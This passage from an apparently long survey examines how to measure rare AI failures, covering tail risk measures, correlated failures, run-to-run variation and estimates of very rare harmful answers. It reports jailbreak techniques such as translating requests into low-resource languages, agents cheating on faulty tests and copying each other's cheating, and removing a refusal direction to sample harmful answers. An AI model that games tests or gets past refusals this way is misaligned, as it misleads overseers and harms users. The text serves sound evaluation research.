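conditional value at risk = (average of L, counting only losses above v + v × (q − chance that L exceeds v)) / q

The first term averages over all cases, counting losses at or below v as zero. The second term fills the rest of the worst share with losses of exactly v, so the calculation always covers a share q of the cases.

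In the second system, one episode in 100,000 causes $100,000 of damage. Over 100,000 episodes, the worst 1% are 1,000 episodes that average $100 of damage, and the worst 0.1% are 100 episodes that average $1,000. In the first system, each episode in the worst 1% causes $100 of damage, so the average is $100 for both the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%.

| Level | Share of worst episodes | $100 once in 100 | $100,000 once in 100,000 |
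|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the ordinary average) | all | $1 | $1 |
| 95% | 5% | $20 | $20 |
| 99% | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | $100 | $100,000 |

The systems have the same conditional value at risk at every level up to 99%. When harm occurs in a smaller share of episodes than q, this measure is the average divided by q and adds no further information. For a system that misbehaves in 1% of episodes, using the usual 95% level only multiplies the average by 20. The level has to be high enough to separate bad outcomes from worse ones, and few tests contain enough episodes to estimate the measure at such a level.

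For yes-or-no verdicts, conditional value at risk per episode is the same for all three patterns at the start of this section, because each has violations in 1% of episodes. It differs when calculated from each deployment's total number of violations. The worst 1% of deployments have an average of about 4 violations if all rates are equal, about 23 under the beta pattern and 100 under the all-or-nothing pattern.

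In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied the measure to 11 language models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three models, including two of the 11 tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. A formula combined the ratings into one score, which in principle has no upper limit. The main result for each model was its average score on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

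In the totals published in *SHARP*, models with similar average risk also had similar risk in the tail, although the paper says their tails can differ more than twofold. Among models whose averages were within 10% of each other, the largest difference in the tail was about 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, had averages of 0.45 and 0.46, and their scores on the worst prompts were 3.78 and 3.50. The two measures ranked the models in the same order except for that pair, so on this test a reader who saw only the averages would have missed little about which model was worst. The result might be different for dangerous actions by agents, which are much rarer than mildly biased answers.

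### Failures that happen together

Deployments with equally frequent and equally severe failures can still differ in whether those failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 customers each run 1,000 episodes a month on the system that causes $100,000 of damage once in 100,000 episodes. Each customer has about a 1% chance of a disaster in any month. If the disasters are independent, about ten customers have one in a given month, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 17, and the total damage is usually between $0.4 million and $1.7 million.

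Now suppose the cause is a faulty update that the developer sends to every customer, and that this has a 1% chance of happening in any month. Each customer's risk is about the same as before, and the average total is still $1 million a month. But in 99 months out of 100 there is no damage, and in the other month each of the 1,000 customers loses $100,000, for a total of $100 million.

An individual customer may not care about the difference, but it matters a great deal to the developer, an insurer or a government, which would have to deal with 1,000 disasters at once. A trigger that makes every copy of a model misbehave, such as a date or a widely shared document, would have the same effect as the update.

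Even a weak correlation between deployments can greatly increase the variation in how many fail. For N deployments that each have a chance p of failing, the variance of the number that fail is Np(1 − p) × (1 + ρ(N − 1)), where ρ is now the correlation between deployments. The second factor is the design effect from the first section, applied to customers. With 1,000 deployments, p = 0.01 and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10, compared with about 3 if the deployments were uncorrelated.

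Differences between deployments are easy to confuse with dependence between them. If the deployments of the same ten customers fail every month because of the work those customers do, the total is always ten, and the developer can find those customers and help them. If a shared cause makes all ten deployments fail together in rare months, the total is unpredictable, and a run of months without failures gives little reassurance. Testing one version of a model may reveal the differences between deployments, but it cannot reveal a fault that a later update would introduce in all of them.

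*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) summarises a report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes two ways losses can spread. One is concentration, where many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. The other is correlation, where systems that look separate fail in similar ways because they share data, design or patterns of behaviour, even when no shared component breaks down.

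The report divides AI risks into four zones. The first contains limited losses with well-understood causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and for which liability is unclear, and the fourth contains systemic risks whose size and causes nobody can reliably determine in advance. The average is a good basis for pricing in the first zone and gets progressively worse in the others. As an example of many companies depending on the same software, the report cites the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, which had no direct connection to AI. The zones come from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so they reflect expert opinion rather than records of AI losses.

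There is some direct evidence that different models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. A customer buying a backup model would therefore get more protection, though not complete protection, by choosing one from a different developer.

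*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1% to 2.6%. This suggests a common cause that pairwise comparisons do not capture. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Wrong answers in mathematics are not misbehaviour, so the study shows that shared failures are possible but not how common they are among safety violations.

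### Whether to judge by the worst case

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that research on alignment, the problem of keeping very capable systems compatible with human values, must bound the worst case rather than aim for good average performance. If losses have a long tail, a system can do extremely well on average and still be capable of a disaster. Navaie adds that some disasters would be irreversible, and that an advanced model might hide its faults during a test. On this view, any chance of catastrophe is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise.

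In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the three papers on adversarial testing and safety evaluation and the one on robustness. The other six, on training from human feedback or on the inner workings of models, reported none. A sample of ten is too small to say much about the field, and only one person coded it.

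The argument is strongest for losses that no later episode can make up for, such as the loss of human control over AI, which nobody can cover by setting money aside. By contrast, a company that loses $100 in 1% of its episodes can set aside $1 per episode and continue operating. The average is the right basis for that decision because the losses add up, the company can afford each one, and there are enough of them for the total to be predictable. Over a million episodes, the total would be within about 2% of $1 million in 95% of cases.

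The system that causes $100,000 of damage lies in between, and the right measure depends on who bears the loss. A small firm that runs 1,000 episodes has a 1% chance of a loss that could close it, and should care much more about that chance than about the $1 average. An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms can rely on the average, as long as the failures are independent. If one update can cause failures at all the firms at once, the insurer, like the small firm, should care more about the chance of a very large loss than about the average.

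Judging systems only by their worst case would lead to poor decisions about ordinary losses. For example, a third system might cause $100 of damage in half its episodes. Its worst case is $100 rather than $100,000, but over 100,000 episodes it would cost about $5 million, compared with an average of $100,000 for the system with the rare disaster. For a large company that can absorb an occasional big loss, the third system is a much worse choice.

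Evaluators can also keep the average and assign catastrophes a very large cost. This answers the complaint that a misbehaviour rate ignores severity. But the result depends almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe, which an ordinary test can't measure. If a catastrophe costs a billion dollars, changing its assumed probability from one in a billion to one in a million per episode raises the average cost from $1 to $1,000 per episode. A test of 10,000 episodes with no catastrophes is compatible with both probabilities.

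Navaie's proposal is less absolute than its slogan, because it still allows averages to be used where harms are small and recoverable. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie uses that number only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no long record of past failures and no complete list of ways a system could fail.

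Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system, since its possible inputs are practically unlimited. An evaluator asked to bound the worst case can therefore search for severe failures and report what it found and how hard it searched, but cannot prove by tests alone that nothing worse exists.

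## Measured variation between repeated runs, wordings and groups of agents

The deployments in the previous section were imaginary. Measurements of real systems point to four reasons why two episodes can end differently: the model chooses words partly at random, users word the same request in different ways, the tools and software around the model differ, and agents copy one another.

### Repeated answers to the same request

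In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of random word choice. They gave five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 313 harmful requests, with no tricks for getting round refusals. Each model answered every request once "greedily", choosing the most likely word at each step, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness (a temperature of 1). A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and those that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

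| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who collected only greedy answers would have found five harmful ones from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Olmo-3-7B. The number of answers also affected the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

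The right-hand column gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so a request counts the same whether one answer was harmful or 9,000 were. If every affected request had exactly one harmful answer, the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B would mean that only 0.0074% of its answers were harmful. The true rate must be higher if any request had more than one. The column describes what a very persistent user could obtain, and someone who asks once faces a much smaller risk.

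Such a large number of answers also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge seems to have done better than this on Olmo's answers. It flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarms can't have exceeded about 2 in 100,000 answers, assuming they were spread evenly over the requests. If it was as accurate on the other models, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74.0%.

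### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also repeated harmful requests, but used three different judges. They asked an older small model, Llama 2-7B, each of 50 requests 100 times. When the model had answered each request only once, none of the judges had found a harmful answer. After 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one was:

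- 100% according to a keyword check, which counts any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases
- 80% according to a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers
- 50% according to a larger language model with written criteria, which asks whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is

An informal check by hand gave about 42%, closest to the third judge's figure. Some of the answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent.

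The judges disagreed even more about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight of them on three small models. One technique translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong, for which models have seen little training text, and translates the answer back into English. It succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the third judge. Its success rate was the highest of the eight according to the first two judges and the lowest according to the third. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for review merely translated the request, neither refusing nor fulfilling it.

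No judge was always the strictest. For a technique that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the third judge.

The number of attempts also mattered. On one model, a technique that repeatedly rewords the request beat the science-fiction story by 64% to 32%, but the technique was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. When each was allowed up to five, the story won by 66% to 16%. The rewording technique also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

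Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and do not claim that any difference is statistically significant. One judge scored 144 of the 150 cases as successes, while another scored 4 of the same cases as successes. Chance does not plausibly explain that gap, though it could explain some of the smaller ones. Two published rates can therefore differ mainly because the evaluators used different judges, and a confidence interval around each rate would not show this.

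### Repeated runs of the same task

Agents take many steps in each episode, so a small early difference can change the result. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, through the same 32 coding sessions five times. The sessions covered 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. Automatic checks decided whether the work passed.

| Passes out of five | Number of sessions |
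|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half the sessions passed in some runs and failed in others, yet the overall quality score hardly moved. It averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94 between runs. Sessions that changed from pass to fail were largely offset by others that changed from fail to pass. If sessions are independent, the counts in the table imply that the pass rate would typically vary by about 6 percentage points from run to run. Because the pass rate is one of six measures averaged to give the quality score, this would move the score by only about 1 point. A customer who depends on one of the 16 unstable sessions could not tell from the overall score that it was unstable.

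Podivilov and colleagues work for Explyt, which makes one of the coding assistants in the comparison. Their table also records failure to do the work properly, which differs from misbehaviour.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent based on GPT-5 attempt ordinary desktop tasks ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

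Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, two runs of the same model at temperature zero gave different verdicts on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Two runs of a second model disagreed on 12.7%. Runs can differ because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and this order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. Two runs of a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so an evaluator can run the test just twice and halve the disagreement rate to estimate Miller's E[σ²], the variance between attempts at the same question. For the first model, this estimate is about 0.058.

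Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the rounding differences for three smaller models. One of them still averaged 29.0% success but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three attempts. The remaining variation presumably came from the simulated computer, for example differences in timing.

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each of 165 research and reasoning tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Newer models succeeded much more often but were not reliably more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. This may be because more capable models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order.

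Their consistency measure, the average of (2p − 1)², would be about 0.59 for the sessions in *AgentLens*. As the previous section showed, rare violations barely lower it (a 1% misbehaviour rate scores about 0.96), and with five runs per task it is even less sensitive to them. If a task has a 1% misbehaviour rate, there is a 95% chance that all five runs will be free of violations and its measured consistency will be 1.

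Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the customer-service tasks. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is an average, which can hide a rare disaster, and it also depends on how the researchers convert severity into weights. GPT-4o's instructions describe exposing personal data as high severity, but the conversion counts it as medium, with half the maximum weight.

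Rabanser and colleagues exclude this score from their overall reliability measure, calling violations "a *tail phenomenon*". They propose treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, so that gains elsewhere could not make up for it.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) offers some evidence that safety results can be steadier. It ran 60 attacks on an agent three times, and the overall success rate stayed fairly stable. The number of successful attacks was the same in every run for 16 of 30 categories, but changed in the other 14. However, the categories average only two attacks each, and equal numbers do not show that the same attacks succeeded each time.

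### Different wordings of the same request

Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each of 313 harmful requests. It refused for four of them, leaving 309. The rewordings were meant to resemble the ways different people might ask for the same thing, not to get past safeguards. The researchers then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each rewording, using a method that needs far fewer samples than simply repeating the request.

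Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would have changed the probability less.

Suppose that 24 wordings of a request each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and a 25th has a 20% chance. The average over all 25 is 0.8%. An evaluator who picked one wording at random and ran it 50 times would have a 96% chance of picking one of the 24, and would then almost certainly find no harmful answers. If the evaluator picked the 25th, they would find about ten. Running more episodes with the same wording would measure its rate more precisely but give no information about the other wordings. Spreading the 50 episodes over many wordings would better show how users' experiences differ.

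Rabanser and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks, adding typing errors, abbreviations and informal phrases. Many models did worse, although the newest were somewhat less sensitive. The researchers measured this effect by dividing the average success rate with the new wordings by the rate with the original ones. This ratio, too, can hide variation between tasks, because it is 1 if rewording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes.

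Clearer instructions made agents more consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took the added details from the program that graded the results, so part of the gain may come from telling the agents what that program would check.

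A single sentence can also have a large effect on misbehaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When the instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents that weren't given the sentence could also open an empty record of teammates' work, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. A company that describes its approval process to an agent might therefore see a very different cheating rate from the one in a published test.

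### Different tools and surrounding software

Some changes that a person would barely notice also affect agents. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed cosmetic details of the simulated computer between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. For GPT-5, it fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance, and for Kimi 2.5 it hardly changed.

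Rabanser and colleagues found smaller effects when they renamed data fields, changed date formats or made tools fail at random. Most models did nearly as well as before. The two studies changed different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

Both studies measured how these changes affected task success, not misbehaviour. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in 11 models with up to five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Each of the 212 coding tasks contained a trap, such as a malicious software package that steals passwords when an agent installs it, and automatic checks recorded whether the harm happened. Each task also had a harmless version, and a result counted towards the safety score only if the agent completed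 that version. This prevented an agent from looking safe because it was too incompetent to reach the trap.

Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness completed 92.0% of the harmless twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. The choice of harness affected safety more for the stronger models, while the weaker ones were vulnerable in every harness. Two customers who use the same strong model in different harnesses may therefore face different risks, and a single rate for the model describes neither customer's risk well. The 20.9% comes from tasks designed to contain traps, so the rate in ordinary work would presumably be much lower.

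### Agents that copy each other

Vaid then studied whether cheating spreads. The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent in a network worked on the same faulty programming problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose.

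On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, agents did not cheat in any of 3,055 submissions, so an average over the two problems would not describe either one.

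The comparison between neighbours does not by itself prove that agents copied each other, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had a cheating neighbour after the first round. Other experiments supply the missing evidence. When Vaid added one cheat, marked as accepted, to a record of teammates' work, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against this. A reviewing agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

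Calculations that treat episodes as independent are unreliable when one agent copies another. Suppose the first of two agents cheats 5% of the time, and the second cheats 44% of the time when the first cheats and 2% of the time when the first does not. The second agent's overall rate is 0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.1%.

| Outcome | If the second agent copies | If the agents are independent, with the same rates |
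|---|---|---|
| Both cheat | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Exactly one cheats | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Neither cheats | 93.1% | 91.1% |

Copying makes it about eleven times as likely that both agents cheat, and slightly more likely that neither does. In a large group, it can produce many days with no cheating and a few with widespread cheating. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would then overestimate how many groups have any cheating, and it doesn't measure how much cheating occurs in those groups. It also assumes that p stays the same, but on Vaid's first problem the rate nearly tripled in three rounds.

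A test of single agents can therefore be a poor guide to how a group will behave. In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. If 191 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the number who cheated would fall between about 7 and 21 in 95% of runs. In the network experiment, when nobody gave a warning, about 57 agents per network were cheating on the first problem by the last round, and none were cheating on the second. Some of the difference from the expected range comes from the choice of problems, since the 7% is an average over 20 problems, but copying explains why cheating on the first problem kept growing.

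Dependence between agents also makes large tests less informative than they look. If the correlation between agents in a network were 0.1, then by the design effect from the first section, 191 agents would provide only as much information about the average as about 10 independent ones. An evaluator who wants a precise rate for groups needs to run many separate groups.

The same problem can arise with one agent that keeps its memory between tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that saw an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task therefore brings episodes closer to being independent.

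Not every model copied the cheating it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though this result is compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 4%. Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more clearly how cheating can spread than how often it would start in a real company.

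### Thin evidence on the strongest models

The studies with the most detail on misbehaviour used the weakest models, and most of those on stronger models measured task success.

| Source of variation | Models tested for misbehaviour | Models tested for task success |
|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | Small open-weight models, with up to 10,000 answers per request | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 |
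| Wording | Small open-weight models; GPT-5.6 Luna, for one added sentence | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Tools and software | Claude Opus 4.8 and others | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Other agents | GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and others | None |

These columns measure different things. An agent can fail a task in different ways from run to run without doing anything dangerous, and it can complete the work in every run while breaking a rule each time. The five small models that Angell and colleagues tested answer without the long reasoning that stronger models do first, and each conversation had only one request. Stronger models may give harmful answers less often, but these experiments can't show how much less often, or whether rewording a request would still change the probability of a harmful answer as much.

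*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study, examined how small rewordings affect refusals by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested newer models in long conversations with a simulated attacker. Unsafe outcomes ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. They included robustness over repeated runs among their eight measures, but their main comparison gives one unsafe rate per model. They describe the results as preliminary.

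Feng and colleagues may already have more detailed data. They ran 86,496 trials, which works out at four runs of every risky task and every harmless twin for each of 51 combinations of model and harness. A table of how many of the four runs caused harm on each task would show whether the 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 came from the same tasks every time. Four runs would still miss most rare failures, since a task with a 1% chance of harm per run would cause no harm in any of the four 96% of the time.

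Cost is one reason for the gap. Repeating Angell and colleagues' experiment on another model would take about 3.1 million answers. That would cost about $31,000 at one cent per answer, or $3.1 million for an agent that spent a dollar on each episode. Angell and colleagues' cheaper method for the rewordings needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators do not usually have for commercial models.

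## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

An evaluator who runs 10,000 episodes and finds no violations will measure a violation rate of 0%. But a system with a true rate of 0.01% has a 37% chance of producing no violations in such a test, and a company that ran it for a million episodes a day would average 100 violations a day.

### What a clean test rules out

If each episode independently has a chance p of a violation, the chance that all n episodes are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

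(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At a million episodes a day, this bound would allow about 300 violations a day. A bound of one in a million would require 3 million clean episodes.

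*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, it has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest benchmark in the paper's review has 2,100.

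*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers can't conclude from a published 0% that a test had no violations unless they know the number of trials and how the developer rounded. If the developer rounded to the nearest whole percent, 49 violations in 10,000 episodes would appear as 0%.

To make a best guess of the failure rate, rather than an upper bound, an evaluator has to decide before the test which rates are plausible. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) did this in *The First Positive* for a medical screening test that had produced no false alarms in 13,000 newborns. Their initial beliefs were a beta distribution with an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The 13,000 results reduced the average to 1 in 14,000, as if there had been one false alarm in 1,000 earlier tests and none in the next 13,000. With the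 same initial beliefs, 10,000 episodes without a violation would give an estimated violation rate of 1 in 11,000, or about 91 violations a day at a million episodes a day.

The weakness of this approach is that its estimates depend on the initial beliefs. When Smith and colleagues tried two other sets of initial beliefs, the same 13,000 results gave estimates of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000.

### When a test finds a few failures

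If a test finds 10 violations in 10,000 episodes, the 95% exact binomial (or Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true violation rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a test of this size would find 10 or more violations only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, the test would find 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Violations in 10,000 episodes | 95% exact interval | Average violations a day at a million episodes |
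|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.037% | 0 to 370 |
| 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | 3 to 560 |
| 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% | 480 to 1,800 |
| 100 | 0.81% to 1.2% | 8,100 to 12,000 |

The upper limit in the first row is higher than the 0.03% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the interval because its limits jump abruptly when the first few harmful answers appear. In the table, a single violation raises the upper limit by half.

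The relative precision of a rare rate depends mainly on the number of violations, not the number of episodes. With 10 violations, the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one, whether the test had 10,000 episodes or 10 million. An evaluator who expected a rate of one in a million would have to run about 10 million episodes to get even this much precision.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

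If one episode in a million fails, a million episodes produce one failure on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 63%, because some sets of a million episodes contain several failures and others contain none. The chance of exactly one is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

It is easy to confuse the chance of at least one failure with the expected number of failures. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats the two as approximately equal in this case, but they are close only when the expected number is small. A test that would produce three failures on average has a 95% chance of producing at least one and a 5% chance of producing none, which is the rule of three in reverse.

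*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that failures nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is in wide use.

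### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is a very inefficient way to study rare failures. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 500 answers has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. Importance sampling draws the answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues, whose experiments with 10,000 answers per request appear in the previous section, did this in five steps:

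1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with refusing.
2. They partly removed this direction from the activations, so that the altered model refused less often.
3. They kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each next word, or by letting the original model take over after the first few words. A search on 10% of the requests chose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the point of the switch.
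4. They sampled answers from the altered model, and a judge model marked each as harmful or not.
5. They gave each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They then added up the weights and divided by the total number of answers.

In symbols, with k answers:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × sum of (w × h)

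Here w is an answer's weight, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

For example, the original model might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in five. If each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, its weight is 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's true rate of harmful answers.

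Angell and colleagues found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. This reduction applies to the answers drawn for each request and doesn't account for the search for a good altered model.

The only available check on these estimates was a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which provides little evidence about much rarer failures. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated that Phi-4 would give one harmful answer in 200 billion, a rate too low to confirm by ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-7B and the same request, the estimate was exactly zero, although one rewording of the request had an estimated 14% probability of producing a harmful answer.

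In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe estimates of exactly zero as a common problem for methods that search for rare triggering inputs. They worked with very small models and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method depended on whether they penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, even if it is less accurate overall.

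Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure. Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000, and the alteration makes only one of them more common. Most runs would produce none of the other kind, so the estimate would usually be about half the true value. Occasionally one such answer would appear with a very large weight and push the estimate far too high. These errors cancel out on average over many runs, but an evaluator normally does only one.

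Liu and colleagues reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary answers. The average estimate was wrong by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. However, the altered model hardly failed more often than the original, and on disinformation it gave harmful answers slightly less often (2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6%). The rerun may therefore show how much the method depends on a well-chosen alteration rather than how well it works with one.

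Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. While the model is writing many answers at once, the method pauses, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. In the three categories above, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. On a much rarer failure of a small story-writing model (about one in 80,000), the average estimate from its best versions over 40 runs was within 5% of the correct value. But single runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation about one and a half times the estimate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

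The alternative also lets evaluators reuse their sampled answers if they later broaden the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold at which a story counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% off, while estimates from most versions of the alternative were within about 2%. The altered model had mostly produced stories that met the old definition and rarely produced ones that met only the new one.

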